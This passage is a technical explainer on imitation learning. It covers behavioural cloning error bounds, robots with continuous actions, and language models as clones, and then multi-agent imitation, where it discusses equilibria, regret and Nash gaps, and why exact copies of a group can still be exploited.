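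DAgger can still outperform cloning on particular tasks. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the expert's first move follows a complicated random rule and a simple second move can repair any error in the first. DAgger can learn the repair from a few runs and ignore the rule. Cloning has to learn the rule, which takes more demonstrations as the rule gets more complicated.

### Testing the theory on longer tasks

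Foster and colleagues also trained clones for a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game Beamrider, using runs of 50 to 500 steps and scaling the rewards so that the expert's average was at most 1. The clone's shortfall did not grow with length, and in Beamrider it shrank slightly. They suspect this is because longer runs contain more examples.

They chose these conditions to fit the theorem. Each clone used the same neural network design as its expert, and the experts always took their preferred action. On the walker, cloning did about as well with squared error as with logarithmic loss, so the choice of loss was not essential there.

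The results do not conflict with Ho and Ermon's, because cloning can need many demonstrations even if the number does not grow with the length of the task. Ho and Ermon tested cloning with four demonstrations, among other numbers. With that many and a million candidate policies, the bound on the loss is 35 times the maximum reward, so it guarantees nothing.

### Robots since 2025

Foster and colleagues' bound counts any difference from the expert's action as a disagreement. That makes sense for a button press, but a clone that chooses a steering angle will almost never match the expert's exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that such small differences can be much more harmful than the older theory suggests, because in the worst case the error grows exponentially with the number of steps. If each step increases a deviation by 10 per cent, for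 example, an error of one millimetre becomes 12 centimetres after 50 steps and 14 metres after 100.

This can happen even if the expert and the physical system are smooth and stable, so that small disturbances die out while the expert is in control. The proof for this case covers learners restricted to simple, smooth policies. If the system may be unstable, no method that uses only recorded demonstrations can avoid exponential growth. These are worst-case results. The two-legged walker, which also has continuous actions, showed no such growth over 500 steps.

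*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies that keep the basic method of cloning. One is *action chunking*, in which the robot plans several actions at a time and carries them out before it looks again. With chunks of eight actions, a task of 1,200 steps requires 150 decisions. According to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), people often justify long chunks by arguing that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to build on each other. But the robot cannot respond to anything that happens during a chunk. The other remedy is to collect demonstrations that explore around the expert's usual path and so show how to recover, as Pomerleau's shifted camera images did.

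The survey *Physical AI* (2026) similarly warns that a low error on recorded actions does not guarantee success when the robot acts by itself, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the robot meets. But it advises engineers to look for the cause of failures in the data, the chunk length and the training choices rather than in supervised learning itself. It also reports that learning from human demonstrations has solved tasks on which the reinforcement learning methods in the same comparison failed.

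Adversarial matching needs a lot of trial and error, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes as potentially risky on physical systems and computationally demanding in simulation. For a robot without a good simulator, that is a strong reason to start with cloning and put effort into better demonstrations. Ho and Ermon expected that starting adversarial matching from a cloned policy would greatly reduce the trial and error it needs.

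### Language models trained on demonstrations

A language model that learns from example answers is also a behavioural clone. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) applies the same theory to this setting, including DAgger, adversarial matching and the quadratic bound for cloning.

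Cloning has better prospects with language models than with robots. Tokens are discrete, so according to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, error grows at most polynomially, rather than exponentially as found for continuous actions. The same network also produces every token, as Foster and colleagues' theorem requires.

The theorem's other assumptions are harder to meet. People answer the same question in different ways, so the expert is not deterministic. A small model may also be unable to reproduce a larger model's answers, which may be one reason short solutions suited the smallest models better than long ones.

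Length still mattered in Foster and colleagues' language experiment. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to complete strings of brackets by closing every open bracket in the right order. They then trained a second transformer of the same design on the first one's output. For a given number of demonstrations, the second model failed more often when it had to produce more brackets. They attribute this to the task becoming harder, because the size of the first model's weights, a rough indicator of complexity, also grew with length. If they are right, a longer answer needs more demonstrations when it requires a more complicated policy, but not merely because errors have more time to accumulate.

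Trajectory matching is also easier to try with text than with a robot. The learner knows the transitions exactly, because the next state is the old text plus the new token. It can produce as many practice answers as its computing power allows, without a simulator that might be wrong or a machine that might break. But it still needs a way to tell how its answers differ from the expert's. A discriminator trained on a few demonstrations may distinguish answers by their length or phrasing instead of their correctness.

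## How is matching extended to several interacting agents?

In Abbeel and Ng's highway simulation, the other cars' behavior was part of the transition probabilities, so those cars followed the same rules no matter how the learner's policy changed. Real drivers have their own goals and respond to one another.

### Two drivers at a narrow bridge

Suppose drivers A and B arrive at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge. Each can go or wait. The table lists A's points first, then B's.

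| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | −8, −8 | 3, 1 |
| A waits | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

A *Markov game* extends the Markov decision process to several agents. In each state, all the agents act at once, the chance of each next state depends on all their actions, and each agent has its own reward function. The bridge is one state of such a game, and the table gives each driver's total reward from that state on. A *joint policy* gives the probability of each combination of actions in each state. If the agents choose independently, the joint policy is the product of their individual policies.

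A's *best response* is the policy that earns A the most, given B's policy. If B goes with probability p, A expects 3 − 11p points from going and p from waiting, so A should go if p is below 1/4 and wait if it is above. Because A's best policy depends on B's, researchers usually look for an equilibrium instead of an optimal policy. In a *Nash equilibrium*, the agents act independently and each one's policy is a best response to the others'. The bridge example has three Nash equilibria: A always goes and B always waits, B always goes and A always waits, or each goes with probability 1/4. In the third, the drivers average 0.25 points each and collide one time in sixteen.

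A traffic light does better by showing green to one driver, chosen at random, and red to the other. A driver with a green light earns 3 by going and 0 by waiting, because the other driver is stopped at a red light. A driver with a red light earns 1 by waiting and −8 by going. Neither driver gains by disobeying alone, so this is a *correlated equilibrium*, and each driver averages 2 points. Drivers who choose independently cannot reproduce this equilibrium. If each goes half the time, they collide in a quarter of runs and average −1 point each.

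Learning is also harder when the other agents are learning too. Suppose A and B both start by going 20 per cent of the time, and each then switches to a best response. Both now always go, so they crash. The best response is then to wait, so both wait, and then both go again. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* gives these two difficulties, an environment that changes as other agents learn and multiple equilibria, as the reasons ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does not suit games in general.

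### Treating the group as one agent

The simplest extension avoids both difficulties by having one learner choose every agent's actions. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes this learner as a mediator, such as a navigation app that recommends a route to each driver. If all the drivers follow the recommendations, the game becomes an ordinary decision process in which each action is a combination of the drivers' individual actions.

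Feature matching then works as before. The bridge example has three features: A crosses first, B crosses first, and the cars collide. With the traffic light, the feature expectations are (0.5, 0.5, 0). A's weights are (3, 1, −8) and B's are (1, 3, −8), so each driver's value is 2. Any joint policy with the same feature expectations also gives each driver a value of 2, and the learner needs neither set of weights. If the joint policy's feature expectations are within ε of the experts', the Cauchy–Schwarz argument applies to each agent separately, and agent i's value differs by at most ‖w_i‖ε.

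The learner has to match the group's behaviour, not just each driver's. If two drivers each independently go half the time, their feature expectations are (0.25, 0.25, 0.25), even though each driver goes exactly as often as under the light. Including the light in the state would also solve the problem, because each driver could then respond to it on their own.

Tang and colleagues measure success by the *value gap*, which is the largest loss that any agent suffers compared with the experts:

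value gap = max over i of [ value to agent i under the experts − value to agent i under the learner ].

The two bounds for a single agent can also be proved for several agents. If joint behavioural cloning has an average error of ε in the states the experts visit, the value gap after H steps is at most of order εH². If the learner matches whole trajectories with an error of ε per step, the gap is at most of order εH. The proof picks one agent, treats its reward as the reward of a single-agent problem over joint actions, and applies the earlier result. The same argument applies to every agent, so the bounds hold even for the agent with the largest value gap.

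With several agents, ε is harder to keep small, because a joint action is wrong if any agent's part is wrong. If ten cars each make one mistake in 10,000 steps, the joint error can reach one in 1,000. On a drive of 1,200 steps, the previous section's cloning bound then rises from 72 to 720 points out of 1,200.

The number of demonstrations needed grows more slowly than the number of joint actions. With five actions each, ten cars have nearly 10 million joint actions. If the experts are deterministic and each car has its own policy, chosen from a million candidates, Foster and colleagues' bound gives about 11,300 joint demonstrations for ten cars, compared with 1,400 for one. The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of joint policies, and that logarithm grows in proportion to the number of cars.

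All these guarantees assume that every agent keeps to the learned policy.

### Teaching a swarm where to stand

Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues (2023), in *Show me what you want*, applied Abbeel and Ng's algorithm to a swarm of 20 small wheeled robots. Each demonstration was just a picture of where the robots should end up, and the learner received five per task. Their solver was Chocolate, an existing program that assembles robot controllers from ready-made modules.

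The features measured how close each robot was to landmarks, such as a black patch on the floor, and to its nearest neighbour. Since the robots are interchangeable, the researchers sorted these values from nearest to farthest so that it made no difference which robot stood where. For example, the first feature could be the closeness of the robot nearest the patch, the second the closeness of the next nearest, and so on. A task with one patch had 40 features.

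On four tasks, including gathering in a shelter and spreading out while avoiding forbidden areas, the learned controllers did about as well in simulation as controllers optimised for the tasks' actual scoring formulas. But the learner used 50 times as many simulations because it solved a new problem in each of 50 rounds. All the methods performed worse on physical robots. Gharbi and colleagues tested each robot only alongside others running the same program.

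The learned weights for the spreading task rewarded robots for being *near* the forbidden areas. The swarm still did the task well in all but two runs, perhaps because spreading out around those areas covers much of the floor.

### One discriminator per agent

For agents that have to act separately, *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* extends Ho and Ermon's method. Each agent i has its own policy, and its own discriminator D_i to tell it apart from expert i. Training solves

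min over policies, max over discriminators: Σ_i ( E_learners[ log D_i(s, a_i) ] + E_experts[ log(1 − D_i(s, a_i)) ] ).

Each round works as it does for one agent, except that all the learners run together in the simulator. Training also uses the other agents' actions to estimate values more accurately, but the finished policies do not need that information.

Each D_i receives agent i's action but not the other agents' actions. This is enough to identify the joint policy if the experts choose their actions independently in each state, which the method assumes. Drivers who obey a traffic light meet this condition only if the state includes the light.

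The designer can build in what is known about the agents' interests:

- In the *cooperative* version, all agents share one reward.
- In the *decentralised* version, each agent has a separate reward, and the designer assumes nothing about how the rewards are related. The bridge calls for this version.
- In the *zero-sum* version, one side's gain is the other's loss. If the experts are in equilibrium, replacing expert 2 with an imitator cannot hurt expert 1, and replacing expert 1 cannot help side 1. The discriminator therefore looks for a reward that is high when expert 1 meets learner 2 and low when learner 1 meets expert 2.

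The method is based on a two-step procedure that infers rewards under which the experts are in a Nash equilibrium and then solves the game for those rewards. This recovers the experts' behaviour only if the game has a single solution. For one agent, adding entropy to the objective ensures a single solution. For several agents it may not, because an average of two equilibria need not be an equilibrium. At the bridge, averaging "A goes first" and "B goes first" gives two drivers who each go half the time, and either would do better to wait. The paper therefore assumes that the solution is unique. This assumption fails at the bridge, because rewards that explain why A goes first support "B goes first" equally well. A designer who took A's policy from one equilibrium and B's from the other could put both cars on the bridge at once.

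The theory also compares each learner with the expert it replaces while the other experts keep playing. Recorded experts cannot respond to a learner, so the practical algorithm trains the learners with each other. The paper proves that, without the entropy term, the experts' policies are the solution to both versions. This proof covers an exact match, but does not show how well an imperfect learner would work alongside a real expert.

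### Testing the adversarial method

The first experiments used two cooperative tasks. In navigation, three agents have to cover three landmarks. In communication, a speaker knows which landmark is the goal but cannot move, so it has to guide a listener that can move. The experts were programs. The table shows average rewards, where higher is better.

| Method | Navigation, 200 runs | Navigation, 400 runs | Communication, 200 runs | Communication, 400 runs |
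|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | −43.10 | −25.83 | −13.25 | −10.00 |
| Adversarial, agents trained separately | −39.21 | −18.76 | −11.06 | −9.44 |
| Adversarial, decentralised | −25.61 | −15.55 | −8.06 | −7.34 |
| Adversarial, cooperative | −23.10 | −15.30 | −7.11 | −7.09 |
| Expert | −13.50 | −13.50 | −6.22 | −6.22 |

Each agent in the second row trained with clones of its teammates and met its real teammates only in the test. The agents in the two rows below trained and were tested as a team. With 200 demonstrations of navigation, the separately trained agents did much worse. The change of partners probably explains part of that gap, although training with weaker teammates may also have contributed.

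For competitive tasks, the researchers tested learners from each method against cloned opponents. These opponents were copies of the same group of experts, but the learners had not trained with them. In a chase with three predators, a cloned prey averaged a reward of −93.20, and one trained with the decentralised method averaged −85.00. Rewards varied so much from run to run (the standard deviations were about 64 and 42 over 100 runs) that this difference could easily be due to chance.

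A third experiment changed the surroundings instead of the partners. Two-legged robots had to carry a long plank together. The experts demonstrated on flat ground with heavy weights, while the learners worked on bumpy ground with lighter weights. With ten demonstrations, teams trained by behavioural cloning failed 39.8 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for teams trained with the cooperative version. Practising on the new ground clearly helped, but each robot was again tested with the team it had trained in.

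Younes, Kijak and colleagues (2023) used the same framework in *MAAIP* to animate fighters from motion-capture recordings. Recordings of two people fighting are scarce, so each character learns from two discriminators. One compares its movements with a few minutes of one person practising alone, and the other compares its reactions with short clips of real exchanges. This produced simulated bouts of boxing and Qwankido, a Sino-Vietnamese martial art. The fighters could serve as opponents for people training in virtual reality, but Younes and colleagues evaluated them against each other.

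### Working out who plays which role

So far, expert 1 in one recording has always corresponded to expert 1 in the next, but this is not always true in team sports data. The third player on the list may be a left-back in one match and a midfielder in another, and players sometimes swap positions during an attack. A policy trained on such a list gets inconsistent examples.

In *Coordinated Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2017), Le, Yue and colleagues learn the roles from the data. Their method starts with a statistical model of how players in each role tend to move. It uses the model to assign one player to each role, trains one policy per role, runs the policies together, and updates the model from the results. It then repeats the cycle. During training, each policy receives the moves its teammates' policies have just predicted instead of the recorded moves, so it learns to handle their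 mistakes.

The first test used a grid where four predators must surround one prey. The experts had fixed roles, such as approaching from the right, but the learner did not see these roles.

| | Failed to catch the prey | Average steps to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2% | 18.3 |
| Learners with inferred roles | 8% | 22 |
| Learners without roles | 70% | 42 |

The learners without roles even had an advantage, because the prey had to move last. Without that advantage, they failed almost every time. Both sets of learners could query the experts about any state they reached, as in DAgger, so the difference comes from the roles and not from better coverage of the states. The predators hunted in the same team they had trained in.

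Le and colleagues modelled the ten outfield defenders of a football team, using 7,500 passages of play from 45 professional matches. Simulated defenders stayed substantially closer to the real players' positions when the method inferred each player's role. Training each role separately, with the real teammates' positions as input, produced errors too large to fit on the same graph. In the tests, the defenders played with the simulated teammates they had trained with, while the attackers and the ball followed the recording. The attackers therefore could not exploit new gaps in the simulated defence, so a small average distance from the real players does not mean that the defence would have stopped them.

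### A hundred copies of one driver

Developers of self-driving cars need simulated traffic that reacts as people do. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*, explain why training a single simulated driver among recorded cars and then copying it into every car fails to produce such traffic. The neighbouring cars drive exactly as people drove during training, but they drive like the learner once it is copied into them. One car's small error then pushes its neighbours into situations that the learner did not encounter in training.

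Their remedy is to train the copies together. All cars share one policy and one discriminator, and the number of cars the policy controls rises in steps to 100 in the last phase of training. This simplifies the multi-agent adversarial method by assuming that all drivers have the same reward and that this reward does not depend on the other drivers' current actions. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption is strictly true, since a driver may want to change lanes only if nobody else is doing so. Cars with the same policy can still behave differently, because each sees different surroundings. But if both drivers at the bridge had the same view, a shared policy could not make one go and the other wait.

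The researchers took starting positions from recordings of two American highways and simulated 20 seconds at a time. With 100 controlled cars, the jointly trained policy stayed closer to the real trajectories than a policy trained in one car, and had fewer collisions, sudden stops and departures from the road. The researchers also varied the number of controlled cars, replaying the rest from the recordings. The policy trained in one car deteriorated rapidly as that number rose, much faster than the jointly trained one.

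Neither test included an unfamiliar driver who could react. *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* (2019) used the same simulator for a stricter test on new traffic. It trained on 15 minutes of traffic from one highway and tested on the following half hour, but the 100 controlled cars were still copies of one policy.

### Demonstrations of mixed quality

The methods so far require labels showing which recordings to imitate. In *MisoDICE*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025) drop this requirement for cooperative teams in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each agent controls one combat unit. For each battle, they mixed 200 expert recordings with 1,000 poor ones and removed the labels. A language model compares pairs of recordings using information such as the units' health and positions. A second algorithm turns these error-prone comparisons into a reward, ranks all the recordings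 by it, and passes on the best as "expert" recordings to imitate.

The learner then tries to match the occupancy measure of the selected recordings without straying too far from the data as a whole. It never practises in the game. Instead, it gives each recorded step a weight that estimates how much more often the desired team would be in that situation than the recorded teams were, and clones the actions in proportion. All agents share the weight, so an agent learns little from a sensible move made while its team was playing badly. Each agent can then learn separately, since with independent policies

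log π(a | s) = log π₁(a₁ | s) + … + log π_N(a_N | s),

and maximising the weighted sum of the left-hand side is the same as maximising each agent's term by itself.

The method had the highest average score on 18 of 19 battle maps and tied on the other. In one battle of 20 units against 20, it scored 13.5, compared with 11.4 for a similar method that weighted each agent's data separately and 10.5 for cloning the selected recordings. A variant that simply added the agents' value estimates usually scored less than a point lower, so most of the benefit does not depend on the more elaborate combination. The agents in each team fought together, as in training, against the game's built-in opponents.

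Results were best when the learner treated about the top 200 recordings as expert, which was the true number. Someone with real unlabelled data would have to guess this number, although Bui and colleagues found that performance did not depend very strongly on it. The language model also has to understand the task. It could not give useful comparisons for simulated robots, so the researchers used a rule-based judge there.

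### One person teaching several robots

A joint demonstration requires controlling every agent at once, which is easy for a program but often impossible for one person with a team of robots. Zhang, Mattson and Brown (2026), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from round-robin behavioural cloning, in which the person controls one robot while the others run their current policies. After each round, the robots retrain and the person moves on to the next robot. The person therefore reacts to teammates' actual behaviour, including their mistakes, and the recordings cover situations that the imperfect team gets into.

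The demonstrator's skill limits the clones, so Zhang and colleagues then use reinforcement learning. At each step of training, every robot has two candidate actions, one from its clone and one from a new policy. With four robots this gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The training program estimates the value of each combination and favours the best, so one robot can follow its new policy while another follows its clone. The program also pulls each new policy towards the clone's action wherever that action looks better. When training ends, each robot runs its new policy alone.

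On four simulated cooperative tasks with programmed demonstrators, this method always came to outperform the clones, and on two tasks it also outperformed the demonstrator. No other method in the comparison outperformed the clones on two of the tasks, and on the other two, the other methods took 2.6 to 4.2 times as long to do so. With a human demonstrator on one task, this method surpassed the clones more than twice as fast as the next best method. Each robot worked with the teammates it had trained with. The method is not apprenticeship learning in the narrow sense, because the designer supplies the team's reward.

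*Coordinated Diffusion* (2026) needs no demonstrations of teamwork. It trains one policy per robot on increasingly plentiful recordings of a robot working alone on tasks such as picking up and placing objects. The designer then writes a cost function for the team, which might reward moving an object towards its goal and penalise collisions. The robots jointly minimise this cost while staying close to their individual policies, and have to communicate as they work. However, the designer has to specify what good teamwork is, and the difficulty of writing such specifications for tasks like driving led to apprenticeship learning.

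## Why can an exact copy of a group still be exploited?

A learner working alone does not need to know what the expert would do in states that neither of them ever reaches, but a learner among several agents may, because another agent can take it to such a state. In the previous section's experiments, the learners mostly acted with the partners they had trained with, or against opponents who did not look for their weaknesses. Those experiments measure how well the copies do when all the agents stick to the learned behaviour, but not whether any of them could do better by changing it.

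### Payoffs and incentives

The value gap compares payoffs when every agent follows the policy. The *Nash gap* measures incentives:

The Nash gap of a policy is the most that any one agent could gain by switching to its best response while the others keep following the policy.

The other agents follow the learned policy in both terms. If the agents act independently, a Nash gap of zero means they are in a Nash equilibrium.

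For coordinated play, such as drivers obeying a traffic light, Tang and colleagues use a similar quantity called *regret*. Each agent receives a privately recommended action and can switch to another, depending on the state and the recommendation. Regret is the most that any one agent can gain by switching. The *regret gap* is the learner's regret minus the experts'. If the experts are in a correlated equilibrium, their regret is zero, so the regret gap measures how far the learned play is from such an equilibrium.

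A policy can leave every agent with no incentive to deviate and still earn some agents less than the experts' policy would. Suppose the experts at the one-lane bridge always let A go first, and the learner always lets B go first. Both are equilibria, so the Nash gap is zero, but A earns 1 point instead of 3 and the value gap is 2.

Tang and colleagues prove that the learner's payoffs match the experts' if the regret gap is zero for every possible reward function and every possible deviation. They consider a reward that penalises only one joint action in one state. Any agent can avoid the penalty by choosing a different action in that state, so the regret equals the total penalty, which depends only on how often the policy uses that joint action there. If the learner and the experts have the same regret for every such reward, they use every joint action equally often in every state, so all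 their payoffs match. However, agents can have the same payoffs as the experts and still have different incentives.

### Ten hours at a charger

Suppose two delivery robots share a charger for ten hours. Each normally gets half the power, worth 0.5 points an hour, or 5 in all. In the first hour, robot 1 can move in front of the charger. It would still earn 0.5 points that hour, but the expert controlling robot 2 would then block it for the other nine hours, leaving it with only 0.5 in total. Robot 1 therefore stays where it is, so the demonstrations never show the block.

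A learner now copies both robots. It matches every demonstrated state and action exactly, but when robot 1 moves in front, the copy of robot 2 gives way. Robot 1 then gets all the power for nine hours and earns 0.5 + 9 = 9.5, which is 4.5 more than it would have earned by staying. Robot 2 earns 4.5 less.

Tang and colleagues split an agent's gain from deviating into three terms. The table applies them to robot 1.

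| Term | Comparison | Robot 1 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Deviating among copies, minus deviating among experts | 9.5 − 0.5 = 9 |
| II | Deviating among experts, minus following among experts | 0.5 − 5 = −4.5 |
| III | Following among experts, minus following among copies | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| Total | Deviating among copies, minus following among copies | 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 |

Term III is the ordinary loss in value, which the learner can reduce by matching the demonstrations. Term II depends only on the experts, and it is never positive if they are in equilibrium. Term I is difficult because it depends on how the experts would have reacted to a deviation, and the demonstrations in this example contain no information about that.

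A copy with no data for a state may choose at random instead of always giving way. If it blocks with probability q in each of the nine hours, robot 1 earns 0.5 + 9(1 − q) on average, so robot 1 gains by moving in front only if q is below one half. It gains nothing if the copy picks evenly between blocking and giving way, but gains 1.5 if the copy picks evenly among three actions and only one of them blocks. Two learners that match the demonstrations equally well can therefore give robot 1 different incentives to move in front.

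### Why more demonstrations do not help

Over H hours instead of ten, robot 1 would gain (H − 1)/2. Tang and colleagues prove more generally that the regret gap can be of order H even if the learner's occupancy measure matches the experts' exactly. This is the largest possible gap, up to a constant factor, because no agent can gain more than a fixed amount per step.

The proof uses a game in which two agents share the same reward. The experts follow a path with no reward. If agent 1 chooses a different first action, both agents enter a state that never appears in the demonstrations. In that state, both experts would take an action that leads back to the unrewarded path, and agent 1 could not prevent this alone. The learned policy takes a different action there, which lets agent 1 move both agents onto a path with a reward of 1 per step. The experts' regret is zero and the learner's is H −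 2.

Agent 1's deviation helps both agents here, so "exploited" is too strong. A large regret gap means some agent has a reason to deviate from the learned policy. Whether the deviation hurts any other agent depends on the rewards.

More demonstrations of the same kind would not help in either example, because the experts never enter the missing states. The compounding errors of a single-agent clone, by contrast, become rarer with more data.

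Practice in a simulator does not solve this problem either, because the learner can visit the missing states but has no record of what an expert would do in them. In adversarial matching, the discriminator would have only the learner's data from those states, so it would score every action there as equally unlike the expert's. The learner needs demonstrations that include deviations, an expert it can question, or some other source of information about these states.

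### Does it help to know the game?

A learner that knows the transition probabilities can sometimes work out a safe response. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Equilibria from Data* that in the unfamiliar state of Tang and colleagues' game, one action always leads back to the demonstrated path, even if the other agent deviates. A learner that prefers familiar states would choose that action, and its Nash gap would be zero.

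They then construct a zero-sum game in which this trick fails. The experts' first actions lead to a path where nobody wins or loses anything, and any other pair of actions leads to a junction. At the junction, each player has one safe action. If a player chooses any other action, the opponent can respond so as to win a point at every later step. The safe action differs between versions of the game. The experts never visit the junction, so a learner can't tell from their demonstrations which version it is playing. Knowing the transition probabilities doesn't help either, because every pair of actions at the junction leads to a different new state, and nothing distinguishes the harmless states from the others.

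With three actions, a learner picks the safe one a third of the time on average over the versions of the game. Freihaut and colleagues prove that for any method that learns from a fixed set of demonstrations, some version leaves an expected Nash gap of at least 1/(1 − γ). They define the gap as the sum of the two players' gains instead of the larger one. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 10 points, in a game where no player can win more than 10. The result holds even with unlimited demonstrations and known transition probabilities, and it applies to feature matching and adversarial matching as well as cloning.

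In this game, a player who goes to the junction alone loses nothing against the experts, because the expert opponent plays safely there. Demonstrations that include every state a player could reach without losing out against an expert would therefore include the junction. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) shows that such demonstrations can still be insufficient.

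The counterexample has three states. Player 2 decides whether the game goes to a quiet state, where nobody scores, or to a contest similar to matching pennies. In matching pennies, both players choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. The contest here favours player 1, so player 2 should avoid it against an expert. The demonstrations include every sensible choice by player 2, but they never show how player 1 should play the contest. Player 2 can therefore enter the contest and beat the copy.

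For any method that learns from demonstrations alone, there is a game of this kind in which the Nash gap is at least (H − 1)/60, or about 20 points over 1,200 steps. The constant is small, but no amount of data reduces it. The same happens in the charger example. Robot 1 would lose 4.5 points by moving in front against the expert, so the demonstrations never show the expert's response.

### Perfect copies that lose

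These are worst-case constructions, but the same weakness appears in simple games. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) tested cloning in a 72-state game where two players race to a corner of a three-by-three grid. The first to arrive gains a point and the other loses one. A clone that treated each state separately reproduced the training data perfectly, but its Nash gap did not fall to zero.

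In Connect Four, the first player can force a win. Viano and colleagues trained a clone on a perfect first player and tested it against six opponents. One had learned to beat the clone, and the other five were solvers with increasing amounts of noise in their play.

| Opponent | Games won by the clone |
|---|---|
| Trained to beat the clone | 0% |
| Solver, noise level 1 | 0% |
| Solver, noise level 2 | 5% |
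| Solver, noise level 3 | 21% |
| Solver, noise level 4 | 40% |
| Solver, noise level 5 | 54% |

Even the weakest opponent avoided defeat in nearly half of its games against a copy of a player that always wins. A bad move by the opponent can lead to a position that perfect players would not reach, and the copy may be unable to take advantage of it.

Some of these failures are probably cloning mistakes in familiar positions, since a strong solver can escape a forced loss if the clone makes a single mistake. The grid is cleaner evidence because that clone made no mistakes on its training data.

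The grid also shows a limit of the impossibility results. A clone that used a neural network's features reduced the Nash gap to zero, apparently because it could apply what it had learned to similar states. The lower bounds rely on games in which the unseen states don't usefully resemble the seen ones. But Viano and colleagues found no general way to choose suitable features, and a hand-made set failed on the same grid.

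### What an exact match does guarantee

Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, work out which kinds of matching rule out exploitation. If the experts visit every state and the learner matches their state–action occupancy measure exactly, the Nash gap is zero. This is because, as with a single agent, the occupancy measure determines the policy in every state the experts visit, so the learner has copied the whole equilibrium. In a state the experts never visit, the learner's policy can be anything, even if the match is exact.

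Matching only how often the experts visit each state is not enough, even if they visit every state. Bergerault and colleagues give an example with three states and two agents who share a reward. The two experts always choose matching actions, spend a third of their time in each state, and average 2/3 of a point per step. A learned pair who always choose different actions can also visit the three states equally often, but lose a point at every step. With γ = 0.9, the experts' value is 6.7 and the learned pair's is −10.

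In that example, rewards depend on actions, so matching the states does not even match the payoffs. Abbeel and Ng avoided this problem by assuming that rewards depend only on states. With several agents, their assumption would ensure that the payoffs match but not the incentives, because two joint policies can produce exactly the same traffic and still differ in how much a driver could gain by deviating.

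A learner that matches the experts only approximately can also be exploited, even when its average error is small. Bergerault and colleagues describe a game in which the experts reach one critical state only after a long chain of others. With γ = 0.9 and a chain of 73 states, a learner can get the critical state completely wrong and still have a cloning error of at most 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 2. But another player can take a shortcut to that state and exploit the mistake almost immediately.

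### How hard is it to predict the gap?

Designers can usually estimate how closely a learner matches the demonstrations, so it would be useful to convert that error into a Nash gap. Bergerault and colleagues consider the most optimistic case, which is the smallest possible Nash gap among all joint policies whose occupancy measures are a given distance from an equilibrium's.

They prove that computing this number is *PPAD-hard* in general, even if all the rewards and transition probabilities are known. PPAD ("polynomial parity arguments on directed graphs") is a class of search problems that always have a solution, although it may be hard to find. The standard example is an enormous network of one-way links, where each point has at most one link coming in and one going out. The searcher starts at a point with a link out but none in, and has to find another end of a line. There must be one,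 because the network is finite and the line from the starting point cannot loop back on itself. Following the links will eventually find it, but the number of steps can grow exponentially with the size of the problem's description.

A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class PPAD. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers doubt that one exists. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even when there are only two players and each acts once.

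Bergerault and colleagues show that a fast way to compute the smallest gap would also give a fast way to find an approximate equilibrium. The method makes one action so unattractive that no sensible player would use it, then checks whether the smallest gap goes up. If it does, the equilibrium needs that action. Repeating this for every action shows which ones each player uses, and a linear program then finds the probabilities of playing them. These checks avoid a search through every possible combination of actions in use, of which there are about a trillion when each player has 20 actions.

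This result concerns arbitrary games, and some types are much easier. For example, a linear program can solve a two-player, one-shot zero-sum game. A designer can also test a particular learned policy if the rewards are available and the game is small enough. The designer holds all the agents but one to the learned policy, solves the remaining agent's decision problem, and repeats this for each agent. Freihaut and colleagues measured the Nash gap in their experiments this way. In apprenticeship learning, the more immediate obstacle is that the designer doesn't have the rewards.

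### When copying is enough

With only one agent, the regret gap and the value gap are the same. Let V* be the value of the best policy. The learner's regret is V* − V(learner) and the expert's is V* − V(expert), so the regret gap is V(expert) − V(learner), which is the value gap. Term I adds nothing new because there is no other agent to react differently to the learner than to the expert.

The value gap is also enough if all the agents follow instructions. In Tang and colleagues' navigation example, a new version of the app that matches the old one's payoffs leaves nobody worse off, as long as every driver takes the recommended route. The new version becomes a problem when a driver realises that ignoring the recommended route would save time. This problem doesn't arise when a company runs its own software on every vehicle in a closed warehouse, and it didn't arise for the swarm of 20 robots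 in the previous section.

Partners who are free to choose their actions may still be unable to exploit the copy. If robot 1 could not move in front of the charger, it would not matter how the copy of robot 2 reacted. More generally, the demonstrations are enough if they include every state that any single agent could take the group to.

The number of agents the learner replaces also matters. *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (2026) studies mean-field games, which model very large populations in which each agent responds to the behaviour of the crowd. It separately examines how far the copied policy is from an equilibrium when everybody uses it, and how far it is from a best response when one agent uses it among experts. In the second case, the experts' fixed behaviour can count as part of the environment, so the learner faces an ordinary single-agent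 problem, and an exact copy does as well as the expert it replaced.

That answer holds only while the experts keep behaving as before. A single self-driving car that copies a human driver may fit in well at first, but if other drivers learn that it always gives way when someone cuts in, some will start cutting in.

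## Can the learner match incentives to deviate instead of payoffs?

Feature matching keeps the learner's payoffs close to the experts' whatever the true weights are. A similar method works for incentives, at least in a game where every player acts once. In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) compare the features a player gets by following the joint play with those it would get by deviating. Tang and colleagues credit that work with introducing the regret gap.

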